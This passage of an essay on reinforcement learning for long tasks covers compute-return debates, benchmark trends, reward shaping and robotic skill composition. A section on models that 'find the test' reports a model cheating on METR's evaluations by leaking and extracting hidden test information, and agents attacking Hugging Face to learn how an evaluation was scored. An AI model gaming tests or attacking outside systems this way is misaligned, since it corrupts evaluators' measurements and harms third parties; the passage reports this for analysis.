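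Of Ord's arguments, this one is the most closely tied to task length, because doubling the length of an attempt halves the information per token. Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt, and that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

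The argument also gives little support to separate training. Suppose developers split a million-token task into ten parts and reward each one. An attempt can now provide ten bits instead of one, while a million tokens of pretraining provide about three million. Splitting the task reduces the ratio only from about 3,000,000 to about 300,000. Feedback on every token would help far more, and one advantage of training a student model to match a specialist's output is that it provides such feedback.

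The main reply to Ord is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning. But it points out that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on a chart whose compute axes had no numbers, because OpenAI had removed them. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a widely used algorithm, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch expects that OpenAI has also found more efficient methods since it built those models, when reinforcement learning was still a small part of the training cost.

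Epoch AI also objected to the idea that the cost burden would last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

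This is a better reply to Ord on deployment costs than on training costs, because existing abilities can get cheaper every year while each new one costs more to produce. The doubt about the chart does more damage to his 10,000-fold estimate, which depends on slopes from one company's charts. Still, only a large error would reverse his conclusion. Even if the true figure were 1,000-fold, the returns would be poor compared with those from inference.

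Ord also wrote that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. Newer evidence suggests that models are also improving without longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on tasks it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, although it had nearly exhausted the test suite and the plausible range ran from 8 minutes to an hour. The forecasters' median prediction had been only that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since Epoch noted in February that the earlier trend in such abilities did not seem to come from it.

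### Whether progress has slowed

If end-to-end training had run out of gains and nothing had taken its place, progress on long tasks should have slowed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with its time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large collection, mostly of software work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, or at least four doublings in little over a year.

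METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Its choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11% (METR, 2026). This made progress look faster even though the models hadn't changed. The figures also depend on how METR counts cheating.

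In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but it doesn't explain the rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is above that range.

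Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

At Anthropic, progress may even have sped up. METR, which spent 11 weeks inside the company in 2026, estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged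 rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Other evidence suggests the fastest gains are on work that a program can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, but it had too little data to rule one out.

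In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. The resulting report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. The models produced no useful evaluations, in the view of METR's staff, when asked to design new ones for AI, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

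Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. He compared them with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. The length of task that its models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The sample is small, since it covers only a few months at one company, but the tasks were real work rather than problems chosen because they were easy to score.

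Ord had suspected that reinforcement learning would make models very good at whatever developers trained them on, but would produce fewer abilities that nobody had aimed for. The results fit that hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that developers can't write good rewards for judgment. Either way, they support the claim about reward design more than the claim about length. Models have improved quickly on long tasks when a program can check the result, and they still struggle with some tasks that can be short, such as scoring an argument.

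### Steady progress with growing inputs

Capabilities can follow a steady trend over time even if returns are declining, because developers keep spending more. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point about training environments, the tasks and automatic checks on which models practise. According to the post, environments had been improving all along and had already contributed to the trend. This was its reply to people who had expected a sudden jump in capabilities once developers replaced their poor environments with good ones. Progress looks smooth because many separate advances add up, and new advances keep arriving because the effort behind them grows exponentially.

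Redwood's post considers several objections. Developers might have neglected environments until recently, but the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was probably almost as useful. Models might soon build good environments for themselves, but they would first help people build mediocre ones, so the effect should grow gradually. Developers might also be wasting compute on badly run training, but even a fourfold gain in effective compute would equal only about half a year of progress. Redwood still expected better environments to matter a great deal. It thought the industry might reasonably spend a billion dollars on them, which would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

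METR's later findings at Anthropic count against Redwood Research's expectation of steady progress, but less clearly against its argument about environments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, which may have included building environments, among many other things. Redwood had also allowed for a breakthrough that would disrupt the trend.

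If developers must increase their effort exponentially to keep improving at the same rate, each unit of effort produces less improvement than before. Ord could therefore be right about rising costs even though METR's and Epoch's charts show no slowdown. The charts are evidence against the idea that AI development has stopped producing new capabilities. Epoch says that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra inference compute would have let them do before. Controlled experiments are needed to tell whether the training taught them new skills or only made them better at choosing among old ones.

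### Why the trends can't decide between methods

Most of the possible explanations for the jump to Mythos have little to do with end-to-end reinforcement learning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd suggests that it could be chance, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be about five times larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its researchers made the decisive advances without significant help from AI, though Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. The post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, who suspected more or better pretraining. If he was right, the jump came from a method that Ord thought had stalled.

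METR's access to Anthropic did little to clarify for outsiders whether returns are declining. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, where signs of declining returns would most likely appear.

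Developers also change their models' tools, the software that connects models to those tools, and the amount of inference compute, often in the same release. They seldom say how much of the training followed a single objective. A company could raise Epoch's index either by training everything together or by training separate specialists in mathematics and coding and then merging them. Some of the steady progress could therefore come from combining separately trained skills, the proposed replacement for end-to-end training.

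A direct test would train the same model with the same amount of compute on tasks of five, ten and twenty dependent steps. Researchers would train it once with a single reward for the whole task, and once on separate skills that they then combine. They would then compare how the two performance curves change as the tasks get longer. Khatri and colleagues' method would suit this test well, but they trained only with rewards for final answers and never varied the number of steps in a task.

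## Case evidence: why rewards for multi-step tasks go wrong

In one experiment from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) varied only the reward while training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 time steps. The robot earned one point for every time step in which the first brick sat on the second, and nothing otherwise.

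When rewarded only for success, a robot learned to lift a brick, and a robot that began each attempt with a brick in its gripper learned to stack it. But a robot that had to do both made no progress, because random movements almost never produce a grasp and a successful stack in the same attempt.

The researchers then added points for partial progress. The robot earned 0.125 points per time step while its fingers were around the first brick, and 0.25 while the brick was at least three centimetres above the table. The most complete version of the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick, and as the held brick approached the second.

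| What earned points | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking | Nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp much sooner, but nothing further |
| All of these, plus smooth values for distance | The whole task |

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into unexpected failures. In one, the points for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the robot flipped the brick over because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. The robot also sometimes kept holding the brick, because it would have stopped earning points for grasping before it started earning them for stacking.

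That last failure is the most surprising, because stacking was worth far more. With the values above, over 100 time steps, a robot that only holds the brick earns 25 points, while one that stacks it after 20 steps earns about 85. But the robot learned by trying small variations on what it already did, and the first variations toward stacking lost points. A designer who checks only that the best behavior gets the highest score would miss this problem.

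Popov and colleagues also got the simple reward, which gave points only for stacking, to work by changing where attempts began. Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper did not help with this reward, although it improved learning with the others. When they instead started some attempts anywhere along the path of a successful one, every run learned the task within a million time steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. With the fullest reward and ordinary starting positions, learning took up to ten million. However, the starting points came from a controller the researchers had already trained, and the million time steps do not include that training. A human demonstrator could supply the starting points instead, but either method requires a person or controller that can already do the task.

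### Rewarding only the change in progress

The robot that held on to its brick earned points at every time step for something it had already achieved. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out how to add rewards for progress without this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses one point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns two points and a move back still loses one, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes back and forth, and it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated rider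 for driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away from it. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The solution is to give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how much progress it represents, and to reward only changes in it. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

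Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the training program multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For the bottle task, an engineer might set the potential to 0 while the bottle is on the shelf, 1 when the robot holds it, 2 when it is open and 3 when the glass is full. With γ = 1, the robot earns a point for picking up the bottle and loses that point by putting the closed bottle back, so it gains nothing by repeating the two actions.

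The same holds for any route through the task. Added up over T steps, with each reward discounted for its delay, the extra rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends remain, so a loop back to the starting state earns nothing when γ = 1. The potential also has to be zero once an attempt is over, however it ended. Otherwise the robot could collect points by ending the attempt in a state that merely looks advanced. A robot that opens the bottle and then drops it therefore loses its two points at the end.

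The best policy stays the same. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the added reward, this becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

In any given state, the potential lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

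This guarantee also limits how much the extra rewards can help. If the potential is zero at the end, they add up to −Φ(s₀) for every attempt from the same start, whether it succeeds or fails. A program trained by the simplest rule, which scores a whole attempt by its total reward, would therefore learn nothing from them. They do help a program that estimates the value of states or actions along the way. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a program makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the program the designer's first guess at the value function.

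Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value function, because it would make learning easy. But a designer who had that function would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues tested approximations in grid worlds. The agent lost one point per step and moved in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so they based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the points the agent would still lose. In a longer version, a robot had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many flags it had. These potentials shortened learning substantially, but designing them required a map of the grid and the right order of the flags.

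In the bottle task, counting completed stages is a much poorer guess. An open bottle lying on its side gets the same potential as one standing upright, although its water has spilled. So does a bottle that the robot holds in a grip from which it can't pour. The theorem still guarantees that the potential doesn't change the best policy, but not that the robot will find that policy, and a misleading potential can keep leading the robot to spill the water or grip the bottle badly. To correct this, the engineer would have to estimate how likely the robot is to finish from each state, which the robot was supposed to learn from training.

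Applying the shaping theorem would therefore have removed the continuing points for holding a brick in the Popov experiment, but the researchers would still have had to work out which grips were suitable for stacking and notice that they had measured from the wrong point. Designing and tuning rewards is still often the main challenge in reinforcement learning, according to Jeon, Heim and colleagues in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

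### When a program checks the result

A robot's designer can measure the distance between a hand and a brick. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI agent is to repairing a piece of software, and developers usually reward the outcome. In his talk on reinforcement learning, Brown lists the cases where a program can easily check the outcome, by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, running tests on code, or checking whether a database ended up in the expected state. But people have to write the tests, and OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks give some idea of how often those tests are wrong.

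SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. To exclude faulty problems, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates in 2024 before it selected the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second review of 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them.

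The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined. That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit examined problems that models had failed, and those are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500, but the audit did not examine the other 362. It was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, since models rarely fail problems with such tests.

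In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one, so models that fixed that bug correctly still failed the tests for the other two.

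Using such a test as a training reward could discourage correct fixes. Training programs for language models commonly compare each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem, and reinforce the attempts that score above it. Suppose a model produces eight correct fixes and the test accepts only the name `get_annotation`. If no attempt uses that name, all eight score 0, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. If one attempt uses it, that attempt scores 1 against an average of 0.125, so training reinforces it and discourages the seven other correct fixes.

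OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of that benchmark. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these further, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

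In this audit, the engineers also found that for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the most common problem was a test that let incomplete fixes pass. The AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes, and others may have come from models guessing requirements that the description left out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

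These are benchmarks, and companies may check their private training tasks more carefully. But experts had already reviewed SWE-bench Verified, and many of the faults come from how people build such tasks. OpenAI explains that the original programmers, often after long discussions among themselves, wrote their tests to confirm one particular change rather than to define every acceptable solution.

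### Models that find the test

A sound test can still give a misleading result if a model gets the answer without solving the task as intended. METR (2026) reports that when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

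METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in all three. METR considers none of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

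The middle row bears most directly on long tasks. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of its informative long tasks, where its estimate most needed evidence. This doesn't prove that longer tasks cause more cheating, because METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects the rate. But a training program that relied on the tests alone would have treated the cheating as success and reinforced it. According to a later METR report, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored.

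### Rewarding steps and grading with rubrics

Rewarding each step of a solution would give a model more information than rewarding only the result, but it brings back the problem with the bicycle. If a second model judges the solution and awards a point for every sensible step, a solution with 40 sensible steps earns twice as much as one with 20, even if both give the same answer. Training then encourages needless steps. Using the shaping theorem, a developer can reward only the change in the judge's estimate of the chance of success. A step that raises the estimate from 30% to 50% earns 0.2, and undoing it loses the same amount. But the judge then needs good estimates for unfinished solutions, which is the same difficulty the engineer had with an open bottle.

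For software, the share of tests that currently pass might serve as the estimate. But partial results give a model more to exploit, as GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions showed. The share can also be misleading about progress, because a rewrite that fixes the real cause of a bug may break many tests before it passes them all. Developers can also reward actions that an overseer approves of, without waiting for the results, though this method is mainly of interest for safety.

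Brown recommends letting judges work in hindsight, because a mistake is often easier to recognize after seeing what it led to. At Prime Intellect, where he leads applied research, several models can check a finished attempt for errors. If seven models agree that a step was wrong, developers can turn the error into a question for a rubric, a list of specific criteria for grading later attempts. For an agent that handles refunds, one question might be whether it checked the order before sending money. Answering these questions takes less work than repeating the full investigation, and developers can also use them to create tasks that target the same weaknesses.

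Brown finds that judges are often good at recognising a shortcut that a person would recognise from the same attempt. But a rubric made from past errors has no question about a shortcut that no one has seen yet. Some problems appear only once training has begun, so his team does small training runs to look for them before relying on an environment. Telling a model not to cheat does not necessarily stop it. Brown's company builds tools for this kind of training, and his account is based on his experience as a practitioner, not on a controlled comparison of rubrics with outcome rewards.

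He also describes ways to create tasks that come with an answer. A developer can have a model write a question from a document, check with other models that the document answers it, and then remove the document so that the agent has to find it. For code, the developer takes a finished change, removes part of it and asks the agent to restore it. This ensures that a solution exists, but the tests may still reject other valid solutions. The tasks in the SWE-bench sets also came from finished changes, which is partly why OpenAI found so many faults in them.

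### Are environments the bottleneck?

All of this work goes into building training environments. In a 2020 essay, Ngo asked whether a shortage of suitable environments could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), and contrasted two hypotheses. The easy-paths hypothesis is that ordinary training will find general intelligence, because in many environments it has a large advantage and training can approach it through gradual improvements. The hard-paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare and most training gets stuck at narrow skills.

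Ngo argued that the history of AI made the hard-paths hypothesis plausible. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but then built systems that were good at one game and nothing else. The obvious counterexample is human evolution, which produced general intelligence in an environment nobody designed. Ngo replied that we can learn little from this about how rare such environments are, because anyone able to ask the question must live in one where general intelligence evolved. He expected that if other animals had as many neurons as humans, with no added weight or energy use, most species would still not evolve the ability to do advanced mathematics even after a hundred million years.

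One reader objected in the comments that environments were not what limited the field. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and collecting the text was not the hard part of creating GPT-3. Many existing environments remained unsolved, and few researchers would have called a shortage of them their biggest problem. The reader doubted that developers would ever have so much computing power that finding hard enough tasks became their main difficulty.

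Ngo conceded that the case for environments being a bottleneck was much weaker in 2020 than for the coming decades. He asked readers to imagine that the field suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If researchers would not then know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, he argued, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them first. He also agreed that GPT-3's success suggested the environment mattered less than he had thought.

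The reader's examples are less relevant now because both come with a built-in score, which handling a refund lacks. The rules of Go determine the winner, and a text already contains the next word that a model has to predict. The later demand for realistic environments fits Ngo's forecast better than it fits the reader's objection. Liu now calls these environments the field's bottleneck, and Redwood Research thought that spending a billion dollars on them could be reasonable. Brown says that researchers can spend months and a lot of money on a benchmark with only a few hundred tasks.

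But demand for environments is weak evidence for the hard-paths hypothesis. Developers would have less reason to buy so many specialised environments if any sufficiently rich one led to general intelligence, but they may just want the skills their customers pay for. The need for many environments is also not a reason to train many networks, since developers can train one model on all of them.

### Whether separate skills need simpler rewards

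Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017) later used a very similar stacking task to test whether separate skills make rewards easier to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, they taught a simulated arm of the same make to stack a rectangular block on a cube. Their concept network is a hierarchy of skills under an orchestrator. They used conventional controllers to move the arm between work areas and separately trained three further skills: orienting the hand around the block, lifting it and stacking it. They then froze these skills and trained the orchestrator to choose among them.

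The orchestrator only had to choose a few skills in the right order, so its reward could be simple. Each skill needed a reward only for its own part of the task. The lifting skill, for example, did not need the cube's location. This supports the claim that separate training makes some rewards easier to design.

The skills still needed shaping rewards and rules for when to stop an attempt. Gudimella and colleagues first planned a single grasping skill, but their training method had difficulty learning it, so they divided it into orienting and lifting. To encourage a straight lift, they ended any attempt in which the block moved too far sideways. This rule made good lifts harder to discover, and in one run the skill had still not learned to lift after 7.5 million samples. They acknowledge that better rewards and stopping rules would have sped up training. Splitting the task made each reward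 narrower but gave the designers more rewards and rules to get right.

They reported that their method needed 45 times fewer samples than that of Popov and colleagues, based on 22,000 samples for the orchestrator and a million for a policy that learned the whole task. Neither number includes earlier training. Orienting and stacking took about two to three million samples, not counting lifting. Popov and colleagues had trained a policy on the whole task from scratch, with a carefully designed reward, in under ten million. Most of the advantage disappears if both teams start from scratch, but it remains if the skills already exist and someone wants to combine them in a new way.

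The concept network had no failures in 500 trials, which makes a failure rate above about 0.6% unlikely. The single policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. But the tasks differed. Gudimella and colleagues chose a block that suited the gripper, and conventional controllers performed part of the task.

The orchestrator could learn quickly because each skill ended in a state from which another could start. If no skill can make progress from some state, the orchestrator has nothing useful to choose. The designers had to arrange these end states themselves, whereas some later robotics experiments train the transitions between skills. The paper also acknowledges that in some tasks the parts must adapt to one another, and suggests training several of them together first, then separating them.

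## Robotics experiments: running separately trained skills in sequence

Suppose the bottle robot has learned to open bottles and, separately, to pour from them. The opening skill works, but it leaves the robot holding the bottle by the neck at a slight tilt. In training, the pouring skill always started with an upright bottle held around the middle, so it spills the water. Engineers who tested each skill alone would have found nothing wrong with either.

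In theory, an option can start only in certain states, so the robot would not begin to pour from this one. A trained network has no such safeguard and outputs motor commands for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Its errors carry over into the next skill.

### How much an unfamiliar start costs

Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ManiUnit*, measured how sensitive skills are to the position in which the robot starts. They used BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities in a simulator, and cut demonstrations of 50 activities into 137,899 segments that each show one operation, such as opening a door or picking up a can. For the tests, they restored the simulator to the moment when a demonstrated operation began, and had a policy attempt only that operation. They repeated each test with the robot's base moved by about 10 centimetres, and again with some of its arm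 or torso joints in different positions. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over 21 kinds of skill:

| Policy | Demonstrated start | Base moved | Joints changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-PI | 60.1 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| StarVLA-GR00T | 63.5 | 51.3 | 28.2 |

Changing the joints reduced each policy's successes by about 56%, but the drop varied a lot between skills. StarVLA-PI's success rate fell from 100% to 86.7% for releasing an object and from 100% to 8.3% for lighting firewood.

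The joint changes were large, though. In a typical test, the joint that moved most was off by 0.916 radians, or about 52 degrees. Wei and colleagues also generated the changes artificially instead of using the positions where earlier skills had left the robot. The 56% therefore measures how fragile these policies are, and the loss at an ordinary handover could be much smaller.

Some of the fragility may also come from narrow training. On a smaller set of seven skills, the researchers tested π0.5, a policy pretrained on data from many different robots. When the joints between skills changed, its success rate fell from 80.0% to 53.0%, so it kept about two thirds of its successes. Three policies whose action networks started from random weights kept only 22% to 38% of theirs. If broader training data explains the difference, better pretraining would make skills easier to join without a special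 joining method.

### Two early remedies

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, avoided the mismatch by training the skills together. A sketch is a short list of named steps. In a simulated crafting world, the sketch for making planks was to get wood and then use a workbench. The training program kept one small policy for each name and used it in every task whose sketch contained that name. The agent earned its reward for completing the whole task. Training for the workbench policy therefore started from wherever the wood-gathering policy had left the agent. The program began with tasks that had short sketches and moved on to longer ones. The method produces reusable skills, but because they are trained on rewards for whole tasks, it is closer to end-to-end training with shared parts than to separate training.

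In *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) left finished skills unchanged and trained short transition policies to run between them. Whether the next skill succeeds is a late, yes-or-no signal, so they also trained a proximity predictor on states from earlier attempts to estimate how close a state was to those from which the next skill had worked. The transition policy was rewarded whenever this estimate rose. This is much like the reward for changes in potential that Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed, except that the potential was learned from experience instead of guessed by a designer. In simulation, the method let a two-legged walker combine walking, jumping and crawling on an obstacle course.

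### From the dribble to the shot

Some skills have so little in common that even a short transition between them is a separate skill. In *Learning to Ball*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated basketball player in seven skills, including dribbling, shooting, passing and catching. Between a dribble and a jump shot, the player has to stop, catch the ball, turn towards the hoop and keep its balance, a movement known in basketball as gathering. Gathering is done well if it makes a shot possible, but it is hard to write a reward for it because it has no fixed beginning or end.

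Xu and colleagues got the reward from the shooting policy. Reinforcement learning had already given that policy a value function, which serves as a measure of how good a position is for shooting. In each training run, the gathering policy took over at a random moment of a dribble. Its reward was

$$r = r_{\text{pose}} + 0.25\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\bar V_{\text{shoot}}(s),\,-1,\,1\right)$$

or −1 if the player broke a rule, for example by travelling. The clip limits the shooting value to between −1 and 1. The term for pose rewards a good hold on the ball and a body turned towards the hoop. The researchers needed it because the shooting policy gives low values to everything far from a shooting pose, so its estimates offer little guidance at the start of a gather.

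At the same time, they trained the shooting policy further. Whenever the gathering policy reached a state with a shooting value above −1, they used that state as a new starting point for practising shots. The gathering policy rarely reached such states at first, so they also admitted a random 25% of the worse states, provided that the player held the ball and roughly faced the hoop. As the shooting policy learned to cope with new starting points, its value function changed, which changed the reward for gathering, so each policy adapted to the other.

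A final network, the router, set the weight of each policy's commands at every moment. It started from a simple rule for when to switch policies and learned corrections to that rule, with a reward that favored having one policy dominate at a time.

| Method | Shots scored |
|---|---|
| Shooting policy takes over directly from the dribble | 1.3% |
| Gathering policy added, shooting policy unchanged | 6.1% |
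| One policy learns to gather and shoot, starting from dribbles | 12.7% |
| Gathering and shooting adapted to each other, switched by a rule | 67.4% |
| The same, with the learned router | 91.8% |

The original shooting policy scored 93.0% when it started from the poses it had trained on, so the full method lost almost nothing when switching between skills. The 6.1% is more surprising, because the gathering policy in that version already caught the ball well, and the shots failed after the shooting policy took over. Training the later skill from the states where the earlier one stops, much as *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* does, reached only 12.7%.

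The router also contributed a lot, even though it added no new skill. With the fixed rule, the player sometimes froze while holding the ball, or fell over. But learning when to use the skills was hard, even when the skills themselves were good. A router that had to pick exactly one policy at each moment, with no rule to start from, did worse than the fixed rule alone.

Some other joins were much easier. The player could go from shooting to running, or from running to defending, with no extra training, because the skills in each pair share ordinary standing and moving postures. Going from a catch to a shot required adapting both policies, but didn't require another policy between them. For passing, the researchers trained two players together, so that the passer learned to throw balls the catcher could use. They reported success rates only for the hardest join, from dribble to shot.

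None of the comparison methods was a single policy trained on the whole move from dribble to basket, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining separately trained skills works better than end-to-end training. Combining the skills left the dribbling policy unchanged but required adapting the shooting policy to follow it, and engineers who add another skill before the shot may have to adapt the shooting policy again. Xu and colleagues later compressed the finished system into one network with only trivial losses. The resulting network ran faster and no longer had separate parts.

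### Planning a way back to a familiar start

In *Decompose and Reorganize*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the learned skills unchanged and used a conventional planner to bring the robot to a state from which the next skill could start. Their two-armed robot learned each skill from about 20 human demonstrations.

A vision-language model first identified the skills in a demonstration video, and a person checked its answers. The system then cut the demonstration wherever the gripper or an object made or broke contact with something. For simple skills, such as picking up and putting down, one network learned to predict a complete path relative to the object, so that rotating the object would rotate the path too. For delicate skills, such as wiping a cup with a sponge, a second network learned to control the arms moment by moment from camera images. A third network predicted the arm positions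 in which each delicate skill should begin and end.

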